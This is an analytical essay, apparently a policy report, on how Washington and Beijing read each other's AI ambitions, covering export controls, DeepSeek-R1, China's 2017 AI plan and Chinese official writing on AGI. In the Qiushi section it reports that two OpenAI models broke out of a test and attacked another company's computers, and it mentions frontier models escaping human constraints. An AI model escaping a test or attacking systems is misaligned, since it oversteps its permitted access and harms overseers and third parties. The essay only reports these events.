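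The city of Hangzhou offers AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) in vouchers for computing power. From Washington, the vouchers could look like part of a national drive for AGI, but they could equally be a city's attempt to attract companies. From Beijing, American export controls, the White House's talk of dominance and the labs' talk of superintelligence could look like a single strategy, even though Washington has repeatedly loosened the controls. Some coordinated programs are real, however, and Heuer himself notes that intelligence analysts see more hard evidence of real plots than most people do.

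### When a precaution joins the other side's list

Heuer also describes how governments tend to explain their own actions by their circumstances and a rival's actions by its character, so when a rival reacts badly to their own precautions, they blame its hostility. Even the CIA's specialists divided this way when Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on their border in 1969. The experts on the Soviet Union called China provocative, while the experts on China blamed Soviet arrogance.

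Many precautions a country might take against an AI program it fears are also signs its rival watches for. A country that expects an embargo stockpiles chips, one that expects theft restricts access to its labs, and one that expects an attack may try to bury its data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumors of such fortification could cause alarm. They similarly argue that satellites would easily spot the site of the proposed American Manhattan Project for AI, and that Beijing would react before the project succeeded.

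Chip controls are a real example of how one precaution can lead to another. In October 2022, Washington restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to avoid strengthening the Chinese military. Chinese engineers then had to manage with less. DeepSeek's founder said the company's problem had never been money but the chip embargo. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek*, the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum says the shortage probably drove some of the firm's best work. Its engineers programmed their chips at a very low level to get around slow connections, and used a form of trial-and-error training that needed no human intervention.

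DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, then advising the White House, called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, used the phrase as a title (*‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’*, 2025). Many Americans saw a workaround for an American precaution as a sign of a Chinese surge. In June, a US official alleged that DeepSeek was helping China's military.

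The alarm became an argument for keeping the export controls. That April, Fist (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* that the controls were the main obstacle, and perhaps the only one, to China reaching parity in AI. A Chinese official who already suspected that the controls were meant to hold China down could take this as confirmation. When Beijing later required approval for purchases of Nvidia's H200, officials in Washington could in turn count that as another sign of a Chinese AGI program.

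Each step in this sequence makes the next one more likely, even if nobody involved wants dominance. The link involving DeepSeek is the weakest, however. Chinese media reported in 2023 that the company was pursuing AGI, so the shortage may have changed its methods without changing its aims. Supporters of the controls can also read the founder's complaint as proof that the controls worked.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a failure of warning

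Washington failed to anticipate R1's capability, but it did not strictly miss a crash program, because R1 was a company's product. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* reports that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, and many leading American developers, said R1 surprised them. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI told an AI conference in June 2025 that her company had not expected a Chinese lab to be the first to replicate its reasoning breakthrough, according to The Washington Times.

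The evidence had been public for some time. Chinese profiles of DeepSeek from 2023 mentioned its goal of AGI and a new 21,000-square-foot office, and the American research firm SemiAnalysis had written about it several times. Fist adds that DeepSeek had published its research. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot as early as the fall of 2024. What the intelligence agencies knew remains classified, so they may have failed more at warning officials than at noticing the company. Fist compares the surprise to the one in 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than Washington expected. Because the government had no analysis of its own ready, its first reaction to R1 relied on DeepSeek's account of what the model could do.

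Some of this criticism is too easy to make in hindsight. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* points out that people who know an outcome tend to exaggerate how well they would have predicted it. Plenty of startups have big offices and flattering press, so those signs would have produced many false alarms. The published research was much better evidence because it described what DeepSeek's engineers had learned to do.

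Alarm quickly followed the failure to anticipate DeepSeek's progress. Mok writes in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on January 27. Fist considered the comparison with Sputnik misleading because DeepSeek's most impressive advances matched American models from about eight months earlier. A state can underestimate a rival's capabilities and still overestimate its hostility. Jervis argued in 1988 that war is most likely when a state makes both mistakes, according to adambrown.info's summary of his essay.

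The surprise changed American assumptions more clearly than it changed estimates of China's lag. The Hoover Institution (2026) calls it a strategic shock because it overturned the belief that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. Since then, the American debate has mostly been about how many months behind China is. CAISI's estimate in May 2026 was close to Fist's from a year before. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez, a security specialist, warns that outsiders know little about the models China has not released. His worry is reasonable, but testing public models cannot resolve it.

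### Watching with a finger on the trigger

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any such project, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). This depends on rivals being able to watch each other well. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to be fairly easy. They suggest that an unknown flaw in Slack or an iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies, and they expect the data centers to be large and exposed. They also recognize that governments must distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service, and they propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was complying.

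Arnold doubts that the watching would be good enough, and raises four problems:

- **What to measure.** Chips, compute and data centers may not show how close a country is to superintelligence, because new algorithms, new model architectures or more efficient use of data could matter as much.
- **Speed.** A breakthrough could arrive before analysts had confirmed it. A government that feared this might attack early, and a rival that expected the attack might strike first.
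- **Dispersal.** Many labs, some with several sites, would need watching. Arnold thinks China has the easier task because American labs have poor security, although open-weight releases help the United States.
- **Provocation.** Spying to measure a program looks much like spying to steal from it. The country under observation might also spread false information to seem further behind.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also say most projections put months or years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence. They expect inspections to improve visibility, and think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to allow them.

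They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but it makes a false alarm far more dangerous by calling for an attack in response. A careful government should therefore want stronger evidence before acting, while MAIM requires it to act before the rival finishes its project. Without earlier inspections, the evidence might never be strong enough in time.

### What better signs could do

The most useful signs are ones that an ordinary AI business rarely produces. Suppose a sign appears in 40% of crash programs and 2% of other cases. Seeing it would raise the probability of a crash program from 5% to 51%, even though most crash programs wouldn't show it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

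Spending may also reveal a secret training run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers developers who hide a run by spreading it across many small sites. Secretly building a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B would cost roughly $441 million, so investigators could look for the purchases, and finding one site might lead them to the rest. No single method would catch a determined state, but several together could. Detection works best under an agreement that bans large secret runs, because finding one would then prove a violation. Without an agreement, investigators might learn only that a company had spent a lot on AI.

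Arnold would also watch algorithms, architectures, data efficiency, talent and energy. Fist wants a dedicated government team, including people who have worked on frontier models, to predict what unreleased foreign models can do from research papers, code and indirect evidence. DeepSeek is a good example of why this could help, since such a team could have read its papers. But companies can stop publishing, and satellites can't detect better algorithms. Algorithmic progress is also better evidence of capability than of intent, so watching it would probably prevent more misses than false alarms.

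Algorithmic progress has made compute a less reliable sign of how advanced a country's AI program is. DeepSeek said the computing for V3, the model released just before R1, cost $5.6 million. Fist estimates that this was about a tenth of the cost of equivalent American models from eight months earlier. More efficient chips also make compute harder to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, matching the performance of a 130-megawatt cluster would take only about 51 megawatts two years later. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run, better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

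Chips still limit how many people a Chinese lab can serve. Moonshot, for example, ran short of computing capacity after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. A large stock of chips is still good evidence that a country can train and run models on a large scale, but a small stock is now much weaker evidence that it is far behind. Analysts who want to avoid being surprised by another lab like DeepSeek will have to take more small labs seriously, and most of those labs will turn out to be ordinary companies.

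## How Washington read China's 2017 AI plan

On July 20, 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It soon became Washington's favorite evidence that China had entered an AI race. Unlike a data center or a chip purchase, the plan stated China's intent openly, and Americans could easily check claims about it. Four China specialists had translated the whole text into English by August 1, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The US Air Force's China researchers also distributed it through the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words* series.

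### What the plan contains

The State Council set goals for three dates, each with minimum targets for the size of the industry. At the time, a trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion.

| Date | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Be "in step with globally advanced levels" | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Reach a "world-leading level" in some technologies and applications | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
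| 2030 | Be "the world's primary AI innovation center" | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

Jeffrey Ding's 2018 University of Oxford report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, cites an estimate that China's core AI industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the first target meant tenfold growth in three years. After 2020, the targets imply growth of only about 20% a year, which is fast for an industry but far too slow for anyone who expected machines to do most human work by 2030. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* compares the 2030 target, about $190 billion at 2024 prices, with a projection of $827 billion for the world AI market that year, and concludes that the planners had ordinary industrial growth in mind. The comparison is loose because the Chinese targets measure gross output, which includes sales to other industries.

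Much of the plan concerns civilian uses of AI in areas such as farming, hospitals, courts, logistics and care for the elderly. Military-civilian integration is one of its six main tasks and takes up a single paragraph. The State Council wanted AI to support "command and decision-making", war games and defense equipment, and it wanted civilian researchers to join defense projects. It also expected AI to help keep order at home, partly by detecting changes in how groups of people thought and felt.

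The State Council wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". Its plan called for China's first AI laws and ethical norms by 2025, along with "AI security assessment and control capabilities", and a fuller system by 2030. It also committed China to international work on common problems such as "robot alienation and safety supervision". Ding notes that this was the first time the government had outlined AI safety measures, but that it gave few specifics.

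The plan sets no goal of building AGI. Its research topics come closest. The State Council hoped for major breakthroughs in "brain-inspired intelligence" by 2030, and for combinations of people and machines whose learning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". These phrases appear in long lists beside quantum computing and virtual reality, and the plan neither defines a general machine nor proposes a project to build one, but an analyst looking for an AGI program could mistake them for evidence of one.

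### Where it came from

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game invented in China. According to Ding, two professors who advised on the plan called the match a "Sputnik moment" that made officials rethink AI strategy immediately. A month later, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what the match meant for command in war. When AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the world's top player, in China in May 2017, the government barred news outlets from covering the match. AlphaGo won every game, and the State Council released its plan two months later.

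American policy may have been another influence. The Obama administration issued the first of three reports on AI in October 2016, and some analysts saw enough similarities to conclude that the Chinese drafters knew the reports well. Ding considers it reasonable to think that American strategy partly inspired the plan, but he warns that this could be mirror-imaging. Some of Beijing's interest in AI also came before both the reports and AlphaGo's victory. Chinese agencies issued the *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center) in May 2016 to carry out a State Council policy from 2015.

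The State Council began its case for the plan by arguing that the major developed countries were treating AI as a way to "enhance national competitiveness and protect national security", and that China had to seize the initiative. Beijing had therefore taken foreign AI plans as signs of a contest before Washington saw China's plan that way.

A Chinese central plan of this kind sets goals more than it commits money. The State Council's 2017 plan set targets for industrial output but no total for public spending, and left ministries and local governments to write their own plans. Ding describes these bodies as competing for authority. The State Council put the science ministry in charge of carrying out the plan, but by December the industry ministry had issued its own three-year version, which appears in DigiChina's *Translation*. The official number of agencies involved had risen to 15. Tianjin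 had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council's plan came out.

Triolo and Goodrich (2018) wrote in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets, and that the bureaucracy was only then "lurching into motion". Triolo had helped to translate the plan, so he knew how ambitious it was.

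### How the plan became proof of a race

The summary of the plan that people remembered came from the *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017). Schmidt was then chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and led a Pentagon advisory board. He said that China would have caught up by 2020, that by 2025 "they will be better than us", and that by 2030 they would "dominate the industries of AI". He added that the Chinese government had said so itself.

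The first date is a fair paraphrase. For 2025, the State Council hoped to lead in some technologies, but Schmidt described this as overall superiority. He used "dominate" for the plan's goal of becoming the primary center of innovation. When asked for his own forecast, he was more cautious and thought China would "possibly" be level with the United States in five years. He wanted a national effort like the one that followed Sputnik, and said he did not care whether fear or a wish to lead motivated it.

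News reports departed further from the plan's text. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented Schmidt's interpretation of the plan as his own prediction, although it also mentioned that he disliked the term "arms race". The Washington Examiner's *Google* began with "China's military plans to 'dominate'" the industry and said China hoped to overtake the United States as early as 2020. The plan came from a civilian cabinet, and its goal for 2020 was to keep pace.

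Others used the race to resist regulation or to ask for money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could make Americans "fall behind Chinese competitors". The plan gives him some support, since in it the State Council claimed that China already led the world in visual recognition. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from Washington to match it. Nothing in the plan supports his claim about China, and one official later concluded that it was only a sales pitch.

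Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China, gave American readers a fuller argument in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He thought the main discoveries in AI had already been made, and that success would now depend on data and on entrepreneurs who could apply those discoveries. A report he had written with Triolo claimed that Chinese consumers made 50 times as many mobile payments as Americans, which meant far more data to learn from. The State Council also counted data among China's advantages. But it acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, an admission that American warnings seldom included.

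### The commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Schmidt became its chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, became vice chair. Both had urged Washington to answer the Chinese plan with a strategy of its own. The 15 members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. Fortune (2020) pointed out that Schmidt owned a large stake in Alphabet and had invested in AI startups. It added that he seemed to be using fear of China to press for more AI funding. His financial interest is a good reason to check his claims, but not to assume they were wrong.

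Fortune (2019) counted more than 50 mentions of China in the commission's interim report of November 2019. Schmidt was more measured in person, and said that the best and most original research papers still came from the West (FedScoop, *China’s lead on some aspects of AI doesn’t mean it’s ahead ‘overall’*).

NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) described China as "organized, resourced, and determined to win", and as carrying out a "centrally-directed systematic plan". The State Council had praised the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on big projects, but it had also made "market-dominant" a basic principle of the plan and given companies the main role in choosing technologies. The commission's description left out the companies' freedom and the quarrels between ministries.

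The final report followed in March. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that they took seriously "China's ambition to surpass the United States as the world's AI leader". This was a fair reading of the State Council's plan, which never named the United States, because China could not lead the world without passing whichever country was ahead. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* warned that China could pass the United States within ten years "if current trends do not change". Axios used a blunter headline, *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021).

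Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research, which they called a modest down payment, and perhaps $35 billion more for chip factories. The commission also wanted tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, but the South China Morning Post quoted its view that the United States could compete without "severing all technology commerce". Transformer traces part of the October 2022 chip controls to people who had worked on the commission or in the research centers around it. If that is right, a Chinese plan that cited foreign strategies helped produce American controls that Beijing could then cite in turn.

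### What the corrections got right

As an alarmed view of the plan was forming in Washington, Ding tried to correct it. He argued that China's AI policy predated the plan, that no single authority ran the effort, and that China was not winning. He considered economic growth the main immediate motive. He also found real debate about safety in China. A book from the technology company Tencent called for "strong regulations", while some Chinese AI leaders dismissed such talk.

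To compare the two countries, Ding built an AI Potential Index from four drivers of progress. Each score is a country's approximate percentage of the world total.

| Driver | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| AI companies and investment | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Average** | **17** | **33** |

China led only in data, so Ding asked how much data would have to matter for the two countries to be equal. If data counts w times as much as each of the other drivers, they draw level when

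20w + 48.5 = 5.5w + 124.6

This gives a w of about 5.2, so someone who shared Lee's confidence in data would have to believe data mattered about five times as much as chips, research or companies.

Ding called the index a first rough estimate, and some of its inputs are weak. It uses the number of mobile phone users as a proxy for data, and its share of conference papers dates from 2015. The figures were also changing quickly. China's share of worldwide funding for AI startups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, putting it ahead of the United States on that measure. The index is good evidence that China was well behind when Schmidt spoke, but not of how long it would stay behind.

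In a 2019 report for CNAS, the think tank that had hosted Schmidt's speech, Gregory Allen found a large gap between American commentary on Chinese AI and the facts. But his first finding was that China's leaders, including Xi Jinping, did see AI leadership as critical to military and economic power. Ding later argued in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that Americans debating Chinese AI focused too much on inventions and too little on how widely Chinese businesses adopted them, where he thought China lagged.

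### How well the alarmed reading has held up

Schmidt and the commission were right about China's ambition. The State Council wanted to build a "first-mover advantage", occupy "the commanding heights of AI technology", and use AI for national defense as well as in hospitals. These proved to be more than slogans. In late 2026, with four years left in the decade, the best public Chinese models are only about three to eight months behind American ones.

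The predicted date was too early, since the United States was still ahead when 2025 ended. The idea of a centrally directed effort also looks mostly wrong. In November 2017, the science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead national work on self-driving cars, smart cities, medical imaging and voice technology. Alibaba became a leading developer of AI models, but DeepSeek and Moonshot, which later caused much of the alarm in Washington, were founded only in 2023. The state may deserve some credit for them, because the plan called for new AI degrees and institutes that could have trained their engineers. China remains behind in chips, where planning and public money should have helped most.

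The plan was always weak evidence of a crash program for AGI. A government that wanted only a rich and powerful AI industry would have published something very similar, and a government with a secret crash program might have published the same thing. Evidence from later years has to settle whether China had such a program. Many of the commission's proposals, such as more money for research and easier immigration for skilled scientists, made sense either way. The case for export controls depended more on the answer, because a China that mainly wanted economic growth could see them as an attempt to keep it poor.

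## Whether China is trying to build AGI

American analysts who ask whether China is trying to build AGI may be asking whether Chinese labs want it, whether the party-state directs and funds the effort, or whether Beijing wants superintelligence in order to dominate other countries. A lab can pursue AGI without orders from anyone, and a government can fund AGI research to make factories more productive rather than to dominate other countries. As of December 2026, there is strong evidence that the leading labs want AGI, mixed evidence on the state's role, and very little evidence of a plan for dominance.

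### What the labs want

DeepSeek's page on a model-sharing site describes the company as "dedicated to making AGI a reality" (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025, *Wuhan’s AI Development*). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems sincere about this goal. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) cites a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026 that showed he was devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, told Thompson that Moonshot's stated goals are AGI and globalization.

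Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, convened a conference called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* reports that he told the audience the company grew out of a question he and his colleagues asked in 2019, whether machines could think even a little like people. Alibaba has used the most ambitious language. At an event in Hangzhou in 2025, a screen displayed "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", and NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* reports that the slogan helped drive Alibaba's shares to historic levels. Some Americans took it as a sign that China's aims had changed, but it was also effective advertising for Alibaba, which sells computing services.

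In 2026, Chinese lab leaders also began to talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces it. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang called it a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese reactions to the idea, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", which could mean that Tencent takes an intelligence explosion for granted, or that it just expects engineers to automate their own work. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers as trying to catch up with Anthropic in this field.

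Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for believing that Chinese firms are more serious about AGI than most people think. He thinks they see themselves as fast followers, who can leave the hard problems of safety and security to American labs and borrow the solutions later. Firms with this strategy can be serious about AGI without trying to build it first.

The labs' statements are good evidence about the labs but very weak evidence about the state. Suppose that Chinese labs would talk about AGI in 95% of cases where Beijing had a crash program and in 90% of cases where it did not, since their American rivals talk the same way and investors like to hear it. An analyst who began with a 5% chance of a crash program should raise that to only 5.3% after hearing them do so.

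Funding is harder to fake than slogans, but it too can be read in two ways. In October 2026, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in a round backed by Tencent, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). This suggests that its founder's ambition is real and that private investors are paying for much of it. An analyst who thinks the state steers companies like Tencent would be less reassured by the private funding.

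### The case that the state wants AGI

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, a research center at Georgetown, make the most detailed argument that China has a state AGI program. Hannas used to be the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China. With Daniel Chou, they argue that the national government shares DeepSeek's goal of building AGI, and that Americans overlook much of the government's effort because they watch only large language models.

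Hannas and colleagues describe state institutes that are trying other routes. One is "embodiment", in which AI learns by acting in a real or simulated environment, somewhat as a child does, instead of from a fixed collection of text. Another draws on neuroscience, which Chinese researchers have linked with AI since 2014. Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and former vice minister of science, described the fusion of brain and machine intelligence as "a new form of future AI". Hannas and colleagues take this fusion to be a continuing national goal. But joining people to machines is different from building a machine that can replace them, and Wu's statement does not show which Beijing would prefer.

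Their main example is Wuhan, where two groups of researchers set up projects in the same development zone. In May 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone's authorities announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. In November 2022, Peking University opened an institute there to build a "large-scale social simulator". Its chief scientist is Zhu Songchun, a former UCLA professor who believes that genuine AGI requires embodiment.

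The simulator is a virtual society that, by one developer's account, contains millions of simulated people, whose interactions are supposed to show how a policy would work before officials try it. Zhu expects it to help govern very large cities, partly by monitoring how people move around. Hannas and colleagues think the two projects form a loop in which AI is deployed in factories and public services, improves by learning from what happens there, and is then deployed again. The developers hope this cycle will eventually produce AGI, and Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the system across China if it works. The country's main science funding agency has already included related work and a "humanlike cognitive learning framework" in its 2025 guide for AGI research.

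The funding guide is probably the strongest evidence that the state supports AGI research by name. The Wuhan project, however, has much less computing power than the largest training clusters. The computing center that hosts its main model had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. That is roughly equal to 400 Nvidia H100 chips, since each performs about one petaflop in the arithmetic usually used for training. The largest clusters have 100,000 or more of these chips. Even the 30,000 petaflops projected for the whole city in 2025 would equal less than a third of such a cluster. The comparison is rough because published totals often mix different kinds of computing, but it does not suggest a crash program to train the largest models.

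Hannas and colleagues could reply that counting chips is the wrong test. Zhu's motto is "small data, big tasks", and a modest center might be enough if embodied AI needs far less computing power. But their theory makes Chinese intentions hard to test. If spreading AI through a city is itself a way to build AGI, nearly any use of AI by a Wuhan factory could count as evidence of the program. A simulator that predicts public opinion would also appeal to a party concerned with social control, whether or not it led to AGI.

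### What the Chinese term means

Part of the dispute is about translation. The usual Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally "general artificial intelligence". Skeptics have argued that in official documents the term may mean only general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can write poems and computer code.

Hannas and Chang reject this in an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat. They say the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularized in English as AGI. Goertzel preferred the Chinese word order but worried that people would misunderstand the abbreviation "GAI". Hannas and Chang studied thousands of Chinese documents and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

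Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab takes a position between the two in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. She thinks Americans could safely read Beijing's term "AGI" as general-purpose AI in 2017, but no longer can. China's new Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so the term must now refer to something more. This change in official language shows that planners consider AGI worth pursuing, but not that they consider it urgent.

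Hannas and colleagues translate the aim of the Wuhan platform as "autonomously controllable AGI". Chinese officials routinely use the phrase behind "autonomously controllable", *zizhu kekong*, for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, though an American reader might think of a machine that controls itself. Since Huawei was a partner and the platform's first purpose was industrial, "home-grown general-purpose AI" would also be a plausible translation.

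### AI Plus and the case against a race

The strongest evidence against a state drive for AGI is "AI Plus", the policy of using AI in as many parts of the economy as possible. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, told Thompson that it is China's biggest AI policy of recent years. He said Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Unlike Americans, who tend to ask whether each new result means that AGI is near, Chinese leaders judge results without that conclusion in mind. Sheehan still calls AI "far and away the technology they care the most about".

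Analysts can find support in Party publications for seeing China's AI effort as either an industrial policy or a Manhattan Project. In June 2026, Yang Jianlei wrote in *Hongqi Wengao*, a Party theory magazine, that AI is a "production tool" and that people do not really want it to become a separate mind. He cited the same Five-Year Plan as Qian, but quoted its promise to extend AI Plus. Later in the same essay, he wrote that China's "whole-nation system" can concentrate resources on long and risky basic research, and that the country must learn to lead instead of follow.

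Other official writing makes the general ambition clear. In May, Yu Xiaohui, who heads a government research academy, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* that Xi had led two Politburo study sessions on AI and considered its faster development a strategic question. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the journal's economics editors and a research institute, places China in the first tier of AI powers. Its title uses a military metaphor that also appears in the 2017 plan, but a government could equally use that metaphor for AGI or for other technologies, such as industrial robots.

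Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organization Concordia AI, gives a similar account of researchers. In *Chinese AI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he says they are less concerned than Americans with AGI timelines or an intelligence explosion, and more concerned with practical uses. That is consistent with AI Plus, but less consistent with what lab leaders said about self-improvement in 2026. Engineers and founders may want different things, or opinion may have changed.

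China's reasons for preferring applications affect whether it might later race for AGI. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) describes China as following a somewhat different strategy "by choice or by necessity", and calls Chinese arguments against relying on language models partly self-serving. China is short of advanced chips, so a strategy that needs fewer of them is convenient. If necessity explains the choice, a larger supply of chips could turn AI Plus into a race for AGI, although Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips is some evidence against this.

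Qian finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to develop slowly, through robots and other contact with the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion in AI capabilities driven by software. Each expectation suits the country's resources, since China has a deep supply chain for robots and the United States has plenty of chips. Qian concludes that neither country is well placed to recognize what the other is building. An American watching for enormous data centers might miss a Chinese AGI program based on robots, or mistake an ordinary robotics industry for one.

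### The warning in *Qiushi*

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an article on the challenges of global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. Much of it covers familiar dangers, such as fake recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that existing law does not fit. It also discusses losing control of AI, a less familiar subject in Party writing. Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

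According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers took the key phrase more loosely. Qing Yuan, for example, wrote *zhineng baofa*, which can mean a burst or outbreak of intelligence. The usual word for an explosion is *baozha*, which a Sina Finance column had used in August when describing how automated researchers might compress ten years of progress into one. The difference is probably small, because Qing Yuan also describes advanced AI agents as continuing to evolve by themselves.

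Readers also disagree about whether the article signals a change of policy or only the journal's view. The journal's staff evidently care about the subject, which gives some support to the second reading. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and attacked another company's computers, Zhong Yan wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that loss of control was increasingly seen as a real risk. Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming edited that essay. They also planned a shortened version of Qing Yuan's article, which the site published on November 27 with the warning about human survival intact.

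Other official writers have been more cautious. On December 1, the People's Daily published an essay by Zhang Hongshi, the head of a provincial academy, who called for audits, emergency drills and human backup for high-risk systems. He listed loss of control among the dangers but did not mention human survival. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) points out that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, did not mention human survival either in his September 13 essay. Chen was most concerned that deepfakes and influence operations could damage social stability. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) adds that his six main risks included threats to the political regime.

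Xi's own words are open to interpretation. In July he called for AI to remain under human control at all times and distinguished "inherent" risks from secondary ones. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* thinks "inherent" could show growing concern that AI systems might behave unpredictably. The contributor also notes that an essay in the Party's top theory journal, published a day before the speech, suggested a wider idea of control that includes protecting human judgment and power. This idea differs considerably from the fear that a superintelligence might kill everyone.

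Qing Yuan's article calls for countries to share tools for finding flaws and fakes, set red lines, and leave industry room to experiment. It does not commit Beijing to slowing down, or propose a pause, a limit on computing power or a ban on self-improving AI. Qing Yuan argues that cooperation should begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, because the major powers trust one another so little. Qing Yuan also criticizes unnamed countries for imposing export controls in the name of security, so a suspicious American could read the whole article as an argument against those controls.

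Consistent with this, Beijing dismissed some American warnings in September as "fearmongering". *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing saw the accompanying calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Chinese policymakers had nonetheless been preparing for some of the same dangers, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

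The Chinese scientist Zeng Yi had made a stronger proposal months earlier. In February he told the People's Daily, a Party newspaper, that it would be better to slow down a little and make AI safe than to risk irreversible disaster. The interview appeared in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). In the Chinese text, he also warned against an arms race and called for an international body with real power to coordinate AI governance. Zeng works at the Institute of Automation, which helped found the Wuhan platform, so the same state institute employs both people who want to build AGI and a prominent scientist who wants to delay superintelligence.

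The *Qiushi* article makes it harder for skeptics to argue that an intelligence explosion is an American idea that the Party does not take seriously. This is not necessarily reassuring for Washington, because a government that believes in an intelligence explosion may want to prevent it or to make sure that it happens at home.

### How opinion has moved since 2024

In 2024, the US-China commission claimed that China was racing toward AGI, but many specialists disagreed. In April 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk held a debate on whether China was "AGI-pilled", a popular term for being convinced that AGI is possible and worth a very large investment. A month later, Hannas and colleagues treated DeepSeek's success as confirmation that both countries were in a race. The specialists Thompson interviewed in September 2026 were less certain than before that China was not pursuing AGI. In November,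 jacquesthibs suggested that Chinese companies were becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they believed in AGI but not yet in artificial superintelligence.

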